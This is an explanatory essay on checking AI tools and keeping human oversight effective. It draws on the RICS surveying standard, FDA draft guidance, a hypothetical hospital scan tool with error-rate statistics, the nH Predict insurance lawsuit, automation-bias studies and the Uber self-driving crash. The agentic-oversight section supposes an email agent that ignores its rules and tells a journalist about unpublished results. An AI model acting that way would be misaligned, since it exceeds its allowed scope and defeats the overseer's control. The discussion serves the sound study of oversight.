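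The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has proposed its own procedure for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out the procedure in a draft marked "Not for implementation". Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still lists it as awaiting a final version, and none seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have left the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

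Neither document governs the hypothetical hospital's scan tool, but the hospital could borrow from both. The RICS standard is better on records and responsibility, and the FDA draft is better on testing.

### Stating the purpose

The RICS standard applies only when an AI output has a "material impact" on the surveyor's service. Examples include a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, a significant part of an opinion, or a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. A firm that expects a material impact must record that conclusion and its reasons. The standard doesn't expressly require a firm to record a conclusion that there will be no material impact, so a firm could avoid most of the rules without recording why.

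Before using such a system, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the task, considering the alternatives and the risk and consequences of errors and bias. It must keep a register of each system, its purpose, and the dates of its first use and next review.

The FDA asks for a narrower statement. A company first defines the question it wants to answer, then the model's "context of use", which is exactly what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use alongside it. In the FDA's example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The question is which participants don't need to stay, and the context of use is that the company will use the model alone to decide.

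The FDA then rates the risk by combining how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high in the drug trial, so the risk is high. In a second example, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also do serious harm, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch. The decision therefore depends less on the model, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

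The hospital might write: "The tool flags possible cancers on chest scans of adults, taken on our own scanners, and a radiologist reads every scan." This rules out using the tool on children, for other diseases, or to clear scans alone. A missed cancer is just as serious whoever reads the scan, but the risk would rise if the radiologist stopped reading unflagged scans, because decisions about those scans would then depend on the tool alone.

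### Asking the supplier

A surveying firm that buys an AI system must ask the supplier for information in writing, follow up if necessary and record the answers. It has to ask at least about:

- the system's environmental impact
- who took part in developing it
- whether it complies with data and confidentiality laws
- permission to use data about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
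- the supplier's liability.

If the supplier answers only in part or not at all, the firm must work out what risks that creates and enter them in its risk register.

The list surprisingly doesn't include how often the system is wrong. A firm must record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but a firm that had tested nothing could apparently comply by saying so. The hospital should also ask how many scans were in the developer's test, what share of the people scanned had cancer, which scanners and software version were used, how doctors confirmed each diagnosis, and how the results differed between groups of patients.

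### How often a flag is right

That share can change what the results mean. The developer reports a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning the tool flags 90% of cancers, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of cancer-free scans unflagged. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely this patient is to have cancer, and neither figure gives that probability by itself.

Suppose the developer tested the tool at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 who don't. So 180 of its 220 flags are right, or 82%. In general:

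share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of patients who have the disease. The same tool gives very different results as it falls:

| Patients with cancer | Cancers flagged per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
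| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% (the invented hospital) | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that 82% of flags were right, and the hospital would find that only 15% were, without any fault in the tool. Sensitivity can also differ between clinics, because patients at a specialist clinic may have larger tumours, which are easier to see.

### Testing on local cases

The hospital could run the tool on 5,000 old scans chosen at random, but only about 50 of them would show cancer. If the tool missed five of those, its measured miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21% (a 95% confidence interval). The hospital would do better to collect 300 scans with confirmed cancers, about three years' worth, and add several hundred without cancer. If the tool missed 30 of the 300, its measured miss rate would again be 10%, but the confidence interval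 would narrow to about 7% to 14%.

Because the hospital deliberately picked so many cancers for the test, it can't simply count how many flags were right. It has to put the measured sensitivity and specificity into the formula above, with its own prevalence of 1%.

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the data the developer used to build the model, and every performance figure to come with a confidence interval. If the developer trained the tool on some of the hospital's scans, the hospital has to leave those out of the test. An old scan recorded as clear may also contain a tumour that nobody noticed, and the test would then count it as an error if the tool found it. The hospital can reduce this problem by using clear scans only from patients who were still free of cancer two years later.

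When a person will work with an AI tool, the FDA recommends testing the two together. A radiologist might catch most of the tool's misses, or she might look less carefully because the tool is there. The hospital could ask its radiologists to read the test scans once with the tool and once without, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the scans.

Tests on old scans can't show everything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it lists ways to confirm that a device works, from tests on past patient data to randomised studies. One is shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A month of shadow deployment would show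 the hospital whether the tool can open its image files and how many scans it flags on an ordinary day. It would show little about how often the tool misses cancers, because a month's scans would include only about eight cancers.

### Fixing the acceptable error rate first

Before anyone runs the test, the hospital should decide how many missed cancers it will accept. By the time the results arrive, managers may have spent months on the purchase, and if the tool misses 17% of cancers, they will be tempted to decide that 17% is fine.

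Suppose the hospital's radiologists miss 15% of cancers without the tool. The hospital might require the whole confidence interval for the tool's miss rate to lie below 15%. The tool missed 10% of cancers in both tests, but it would meet this requirement only in the test with 300 cancers, where the interval ends at about 14%. This is the right result, because the test with 50 cancers leaves too much doubt about whether the tool is any better than the radiologists.

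False alarms need a limit as well. The hospital is short of follow-up scans, so the tool could meet the limit on misses and still raise too many false alarms to be fit for use there.

The FDA recommends that companies write the whole test plan in advance, discuss it with the agency, and set stricter pass marks for riskier models. Their final report should describe any departure from the plan, for example if the hospital threw out 20 blurry scans after seeing that the tool had missed the cancers on them.

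Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose the hospital also checks whether the tool files each result under the right patient, and finds no mistakes in 300 scans. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is:

(1 − p)^300

If a hospital tests a tool on 300 scans and it never puts a result in the wrong patient's file, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. A tool with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, and over 10,000 scans a year it would misfile about 100 results. Dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without an error. These estimates assume that the test scans are a fair sample of the ones the tool will process in use.

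A tool that fails isn't necessarily useless. The FDA lists five possible responses:

- use other evidence alongside the model, so that less depends on it
- test more rigorously or add more development data
- add controls to reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject the proposed use or revise it.

If the hospital narrowed the use to its newer scanners, for example, it would have to go back and assess the tool on those.

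### Writing the decision down

Under the RICS standard, a surveyor must use her professional judgement to decide whether an AI output is reliable, and must put the decision in writing. The record has to cover:

- any assumptions she made
- her main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen it
- how the concerns affect the output's overall reliability, and whether it can reasonably serve its purpose.

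Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, give the example of an AI system that summarises a lease but misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. A break clause lets the landlord or tenant end the lease early. A surveyor might record her assumption that the system had received the whole lease, and her concern that it would overlook break clauses, because it had missed two in twenty leases she checked. She could lessen that concern by reading the break clauses in the original lease. She might then conclude that the summary was good enough for rents and dates, but not for advising the tenant on when he could leave.

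A qualified, named surveyor who accepts responsibility for using the output must prepare the record or supervise whoever does. If the surveyor decides the output isn't fit for purpose, she or the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why. The firm must also tell clients beforehand when and why it will use AI. RICS makes firms responsible for the supplier checks and the risk register, individual members responsible for having a basic knowledge of AI, and both responsible for the reliability decision. RICS can consider the standard in disciplinary proceedings.

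Naming a responsible person makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else checked, which is the concern behind the problem of many hands. The FDA's draft calls for a report on the tests but doesn't call for any individual to accept responsibility for it. However, a surveyor could complete the RICS record without measuring any error rates.

The person who approved a system may be slow to notice that it is failing. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to name who is responsible for using the system's outputs, monitoring its performance and managing the data, and recommends that one person shouldn't hold all three roles. A hospital, for example, could have its medical director approve a tool and a statistician from another department monitor it.

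### Sampling the output

RICS accepts that a firm producing thousands of automated valuations can't practically make a written decision on every output. The firm must instead check random "dip samples" of its outputs at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those nobody checked. The standard doesn't say how large the samples should be.

They often need to be larger than people expect. Suppose the hospital's tool also describes where in the lung each suspicious shadow lies, and gets 2% of these descriptions wrong. The chance that a random sample of n descriptions contains at least one error is:

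1 − 0.98^n

A sample of 50 descriptions has about a 64% chance of including at least one error, so more than a third of such samples would contain none. The hospital would need to check 149 descriptions to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

At an error rate of 2%, a monthly sample of 149 will contain about three errors on average, so finding one doesn't show that the tool has got worse. The hospital could investigate when a sample contains seven or more, which would happen by chance in about 3% of months if the rate were still 2%. If the rate had risen to 5%, the hospital would notice within a month about 62% of the time and within two months about 86% of the time.

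Random samples are much worse at finding missed cancers. Of the 9,415 scans a year that the tool doesn't flag, only 10 show a cancer. A second radiologist who reread 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding one, and she would have to reread more than 2,000 for a 95% chance. It would take less work to check, whenever the hospital diagnoses a lung cancer, whether the tool failed to flag an earlier scan of the same patient. This is slow, but it concentrates on the errors that matter most.

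The same problem affects an idea in the FDA's discussion paper. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including having clinicians review a sample of outputs. This could work for common errors that a clinician can recognise immediately, but catching rare and serious ones would require huge samples, and patients might be harmed before anyone noticed.

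The FDA has taken a much stricter line on drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a warning letter to a company that had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This seems reasonable for specifications, because one mistake could spoil every batch made from them, whereas a wrong valuation mostly harms one client. But as National Law Review points out, the FDA hasn't made clear how much review is enough, and staff who may be held responsible have little reason to review less, even when a tool has proved reliable.

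### Deciding when to stop

Surveying firms must review and update their risk register at least every three months. For each risk, the register lists its likelihood and impact, the plan for managing it, how much risk the firm will accept, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who decide how the firm uses AI must do the review, so that the people who read about a problem can act on it.

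Three months is too long to leave some problems undetected, since the hospital would scan about 2,500 people in that time. The hospital should also list events that require a new assessment straight away, such as a new scanner, a software update, a new group of patients, or seven errors in a monthly sample. The FDA similarly recommends that drug manufacturers decide in advance what they will measure, how often, and what will trigger a retest.

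The hospital should stop using the tool immediately in some cases, for example if it attaches results to the wrong patients. On every shift, the hospital needs to name someone who can switch the tool off without asking permission. It also needs enough radiologists to keep working without the tool, or that person will hesitate to switch it off.

### How the procedure fails

A supplier may withhold information to protect trade secrets, or it may not have the information itself. Mintz notes that makers of generative AI devices can have little insight into the general-purpose models they build on. The RICS standard lets a firm buy the system anyway if it records the risk. It is a sign of trouble if an entry such as "awaiting supplier's reply" stays on the register quarter after quarter while the firm keeps using the system. The hospital has more bargaining power before it pays, so it should make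 the answers a condition of the contract. Local tests can fill some of the gaps, but they won't reveal, for instance, whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

A supplier may change a model after it has been tested, even if a regulator has approved it. R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* explains that, under final guidance from August 2025, the FDA can authorise planned changes to a medical device's algorithm in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. Patients can then benefit sooner from improvements, but a change that helps on average may still do harm where the scanners are old.

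The obvious sign that a tool has changed since testing is a version number that doesn't match the one in the test record. The version number isn't always enough, because a generative AI device can also change through its prompts, safeguards or the way it looks up information, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes. A better check is to run the same 100 old scans through the tool every month. If the scan tool normally gives identical results on identical images, any difference means something has changed. A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital would have to compare its scores over many questions.

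**People start using the system for something else.** The emergency department might try the tool on teenagers, or a busy doctor might tell patients that an unflagged scan means they are healthy. Each step may seem sensible to the person taking it, and nobody makes a decision that would prompt a new assessment. The hospital can check the tool's logs for scans from a department or age group outside the written purpose, which are a clear sign of a new use. It can also track the share of scans that the tool flags, which should be a little under 6%. If that share climbs to 9%, the patients, the scanners or the tool must have changed. The logs don't record what doctors tell their patients, so someone has to ask the doctors.

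**The written decision becomes boilerplate.** A surveyor who handles 20 AI summaries a day will soon be tempted to copy the concerns she wrote the day before. Identical wording across files is a sign of this, especially if she never rejects an output. The FDA drew a similar conclusion in a case that didn't involve AI. Mintz describes a September 2026 warning letter to a pharmacy that made its own versions of drugs already on the market. The prescriber has to record why an individual patient needs a different version, but many of the pharmacy's orders gave reasons in "verbatim" language, which suggested to the FDA that prescribers had picked them from a ready-made list.

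Identical wording is a reason to look more closely, though two similar leases may raise exactly the same concern. A manager could pick one file a month at random and ask the surveyor to recall, without looking at the form, what worried her about that summary and what she did about it.

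## When the human reviewer cannot really judge

A surveyor who copies concerns from an earlier form into a new one is still recorded as the person who checked. The same thing can happen on a much larger scale, and a lawsuit in Minnesota may show whether it happened at UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Many older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, through a private plan. UnitedHealth's plans pay for a patient to recover in a nursing home after a hospital stay, as long as she needs skilled care there every day. A company called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages these stays using a tool called nH Predict. The Hospitalist reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the tool uses the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation to compare her with a database of 6 million patients,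 then estimates how long she will need to stay and when she should leave.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of who relies on the estimate. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals. They use the estimate to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs care. A coordinator can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. If she is unsure, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who, according to UnitedHealth, decide without relying on nH Predict.

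This arrangement is sensible in principle. It resembles the one at the benefits agency, which lets a computer approve claims but sends every proposed refusal to an official.

Staff gave a different account to the health news site STAT, which published its investigation in 2023. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the company set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, then narrowed it to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the doctors reviewing the case deferred to the algorithm. According to the Online Journalism Awards' entry for the series, *Denied by AI*, employees who didn't keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

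A target like that leaves very little room for judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target applies to their total of 1,000 days. A 3% target gives her 30 days to spare, and a 1% target gives her 10. If one patient falls and needs another two weeks, she will miss the 1% target unless other patients leave early. She still has the authority to approve the two weeks, but she could lose her job for doing so.

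UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool to refuse care, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A Senate investigation found in 2024 that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool, and any of these could have caused the rise. The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. Only 0.2% of policyholders appealed, however, and they may have had unusually strong cases.

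The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Its plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it paid, evaluated and disciplined coordinators and reviewing doctors, and on its internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. The order left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

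In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations and says the case shouldn't proceed as a class action. The court hasn't decided that question yet. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027, but the date may slip because the court has since given the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose other new deadlines.

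### How review fails

The allegations about nH Predict mostly concern incentives, but a reviewer can fail for several other reasons. The best known is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

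Automation bias can also make people stop looking when a machine raises no alarm. This is the greater danger at the invented hospital, because the cancers its tool misses are all on scans it didn't flag.

It isn't always irrational to defer to a machine. Suppose a benefits system errs in 2% of cases, an official working alone errs in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each case has a yes-or-no answer, they will disagree in two situations:

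- the system is right and the official is wrong: 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases
- the system is wrong and the official is right: 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of cases.

When the official and the system disagree, the system will therefore be right about 84% of the time. An official who notices this has a good reason to defer to it every time, but then she catches none of its errors. She improves on the system's decisions only if she can tell when it is wrong, perhaps because she has read a letter from the claimant that the system never received.

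Reading the letter takes time. An official who has to make 300 decisions in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a sum, but not to read a medical history. Some reviewers seem to have had far less. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests that software had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered simple, cheap treatments that patients had already received, but nobody can read even a simple claim in 1.2 seconds.

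Extra time does not help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the output with. If she sees only the system's summary of a case, she can judge whether the summary is clearly written but not whether it left something out. She may also be unable to find out where the system tends to fail. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that an employer may struggle to oversee hiring software when even its developer knows too little about the general-purpose model it is built on.

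A reviewer may also see a problem but lack the authority to fix it. A radiologist can usually ignore one wrong flag, but if she sees ten in a morning, she may only be able to report them and carry on.

Finally, agreeing is often safer for the reviewer. An official who accepts a wrong recommendation can explain that she followed the system, but she has no such excuse if she overrides a right one. Overriding also usually takes longer, since she has to write down her reasons. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff who accept outputs quickly.

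An organisation has to know which of these problems it has, because the remedies differ. Training may help someone who doesn't know how the tool fails, but it won't help a coordinator who knows that her patient needs another week and is afraid to say so.

### Evidence on human review

Governments often rely on human review without evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be able to override the software, and some asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm if it can point to an official who will check it. Green would require the agency to produce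 evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm.

The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

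The average combines very different results from different tasks. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who knew something about birds were probably better at telling when the AI was wrong.

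Combining people and AI also worked less well for decisions than for creating things such as text and images. Decisions showed a clear loss, while creative work showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative work. The loss on decisions is bad news for oversight, since reviewers mostly make decisions. Reviewers will also be the weaker partner more often as AI systems improve.

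The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a capable language model at work. Newer experiments have found similar results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

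Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases, so an employer could not have relied on them to catch the bias.

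Rewards don't seem to solve the problem either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot set up to get some of them wrong. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a further experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

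The chatbots in these experiments are weaker than the best current models. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice, and users would have more reason to trust it.

This evidence doesn't show how well review works in a particular workplace. Most experiments last about an hour, and many use volunteers with no experience of the task. A real reviewer could do better than the volunteers, because she has colleagues to ask and may face a patient who is obviously too ill to go home. But she could also do worse, because after 200 correct outputs in a row she may have stopped expecting an error, whereas the doctors in Pakistan met errors in half of their cases. Laboratory experiments don't reproduce the effects of two years of such work, or of a manager asking why her cases take so long.

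*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial (MASAI)* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports some encouraging evidence from clinics in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial included about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each scan and marked suspicious areas, and the clinics sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The radiologists in this group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't measure how often they caught the software's mistakes, so it isn't direct evidence that oversight works. But it does show that people and AI can do better together than people alone in ordinary practice, when someone has thought carefully about which cases need more attention.

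### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't really judge may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

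On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the probable cause was her failure to do this, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip.

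The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid needless braking, Uber had added a one-second delay before the software reacted to an emergency, and it had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The software sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to react.

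Uber could also have foreseen that its operators would stop paying attention. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and managers rarely looked at the video of the operator. The investigators listed Uber's weak supervision and poor safety culture among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's lack of oversight of such tests.

The legal outcome was much more one-sided. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor said she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

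Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have kept her eyes on the road, and an attentive driver might well have stopped in time. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, since Vasquez had more control than an official with 1.2 seconds per claim. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and did little to check that she was doing it. Criminal law had a charge that fit looking away from the road, but the prosecutor saw none that fit Uber's decision to make one tired or bored person the last safeguard.

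### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where it is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
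- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The developer can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

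Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When these postponed rules take effect, an employer will no longer satisfy the law by simply telling a junior recruiter to watch the hiring software.

These are sensible requirements, but an organisation could probably meet most of them with a training course and a stop button. Neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch or how long she should have for each case. The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks especially weak after the experiment in Pakistan, where trained doctors still followed bad advice. The strongest requirement in Article 26(2) may be that reviewers have "authority". A regulator could reasonably argue that a nurse who will be dismissed for overriding a prediction doesn't have the authority to override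 it, even if her job description grants it.

Requiring two reviewers also helps less if each assumes that the other has looked properly. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found that the overseers' responsibilities could become blurred in this way.

### Four conditions, and how to check them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer has to meet. She needs enough *causal power* to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs *epistemic access*, meaning she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the situation. She needs *self-control*, so that she isn't, for example, too tired or distracted to act as she intends. And she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she is trying to reduce the risks.

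Vasquez failed on self-control, and because the alarm came late, she could see little of what the software was doing. If the reports are right, the nH Predict coordinators knew enough, but the company gave them a strong reason to aim for the predicted date instead of the patient's recovery.

Gaube and colleagues break the second condition down further. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Suppose the hospital's tool is meant to display a warning when an image is too grainy. The warning can fail in three ways, and each needs a different repair. It might not appear on the radiologist's screen. It might appear in small grey type that she overlooks. Or she might see it and wrongly assume that the tool has corrected for the problem.

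An organisation can test for all four conditions:

| Condition | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ask a reviewer to stop the system on an ordinary working day | She has to find a manager first |
| Epistemic access | Plant known errors, and log which documents reviewers open | She misses most of the errors, or never opens the original file |
| Self-control | Record the time spent on each case | Times fall sharply towards the end of a shift |
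| Fitting intentions | Read the targets and bonus rules, and ask what happened to people who overrode the system | Overriding counts against them |

The most obvious figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but otherwise the figure says little by itself. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases. One reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. Another catches 10% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs:

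- first reviewer: 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.2%
- second reviewer: 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.2%

They have the same override rate, but the first is useful and the second does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Setting a target for overrides would be even worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing outputs at random.

The hospital can distinguish between the two reviewers by planting errors. Airports have done this for years with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The hospital could take 40 old scans with confirmed cancers that the tool had missed and slip them into a radiologist's queue over several months. If she found 24 of them, her catch rate would be 60%, though with so few scans the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. The hospital should tell its radiologists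 about the planted scans, but not when they will appear, and keep the results out of real patients' records.

The result may still overstate how well reviewers catch errors. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, so planting many errors can make reviewers more alert than usual. They may also learn to recognise the planted cases, for instance if the old scans have a different date format.

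Time per case is easier to record. It is most useful for finding reviews that can't have been genuine, such as a 60-page file approved in 20 seconds. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have taken a break. If managers begin to reward long reviews, reviewers will probably take more breaks while a case is open.

Testing whether a radiologist has the power to stop the system takes a little courage. The hospital could ask her to switch the tool off during a busy shift. If the queue doubled and a manager asked her to turn it back on, the hospital would know that she couldn't really stop it.

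One reviewer can't do all of this. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch for patterns over weeks, and people who enforce the rules. A radiologist will hardly notice if the share of cancers they miss rises from one in ten to one in seven, but a statistician with a year of records might.

### Systems that act without waiting

Checking each output becomes much harder when an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps by itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email. It sorts messages, drafts and sends routine replies, and arranges meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If the leader approved every action, she might as well answer the email herself. If she read only a monthly summary, she could find out too late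 that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished results.

They propose that she do more of the work beforehand. She would write down the agent's rules and priorities, and when it must stop and ask her. For example, she might tell it never to discuss unpublished work and to pass on every message from a journalist. While it was working, she would step in only when one of her conditions was met. Afterwards she would read its logs and revise the rules.

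This is a more realistic job for a person than approving actions all day, but it requires the research leader to foresee what could go wrong. A journalist, for example, might write from a private address without mentioning their profession. The agent might also misread or ignore a rule. She would depend on the logs to find that out, so someone has to check that they record what the agent actually did. Planted cases could help here too. She could send the agent a message from an invented journalist and see whether it asked her what to do.

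### Whether poor oversight is better than none

Someone might accept all this evidence and still want to keep the human reviewer. Even a reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors spares some people from harm. She may also stop an absurd mistake that no designer foresaw, such as a bill for a million pounds, and a claimant can at least talk to her.

This is a good argument if the organisation will use the system anyway and the reviewer costs little, but not if the organisation uses the system only because it trusts the reviewer to catch mistakes. In an invented example, officials working without AI make mistakes in 3% of benefit decisions. A new system would make mistakes in 5%, so the agency would normally reject it. But the agency buys the system because it expects reviewers to catch 80% of those mistakes, which would bring the rate down to 1%. The reviewers catch only 10%, so the rate is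 4.5%. They are better than nothing, but claimants are still worse off than before the agency bought the system, which is the harm Green had in mind.

Poor review can also displace better safeguards. An agency that believes its officials will catch mistakes may spend less on testing or make decisions harder to appeal. If something goes wrong, the official is on record as responsible. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

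The agency could keep its reviewers, measure what share of the system's errors they catch, and decide whether to use the system based on that share. If they catch 10%, the system has to be good enough to use with 90% of its errors getting through. The agency could also send its officials only the most doubtful cases. An official who reviewed 30 cases a day instead of 300 would have 16 minutes for each.

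## Tracing a harm back to human choices

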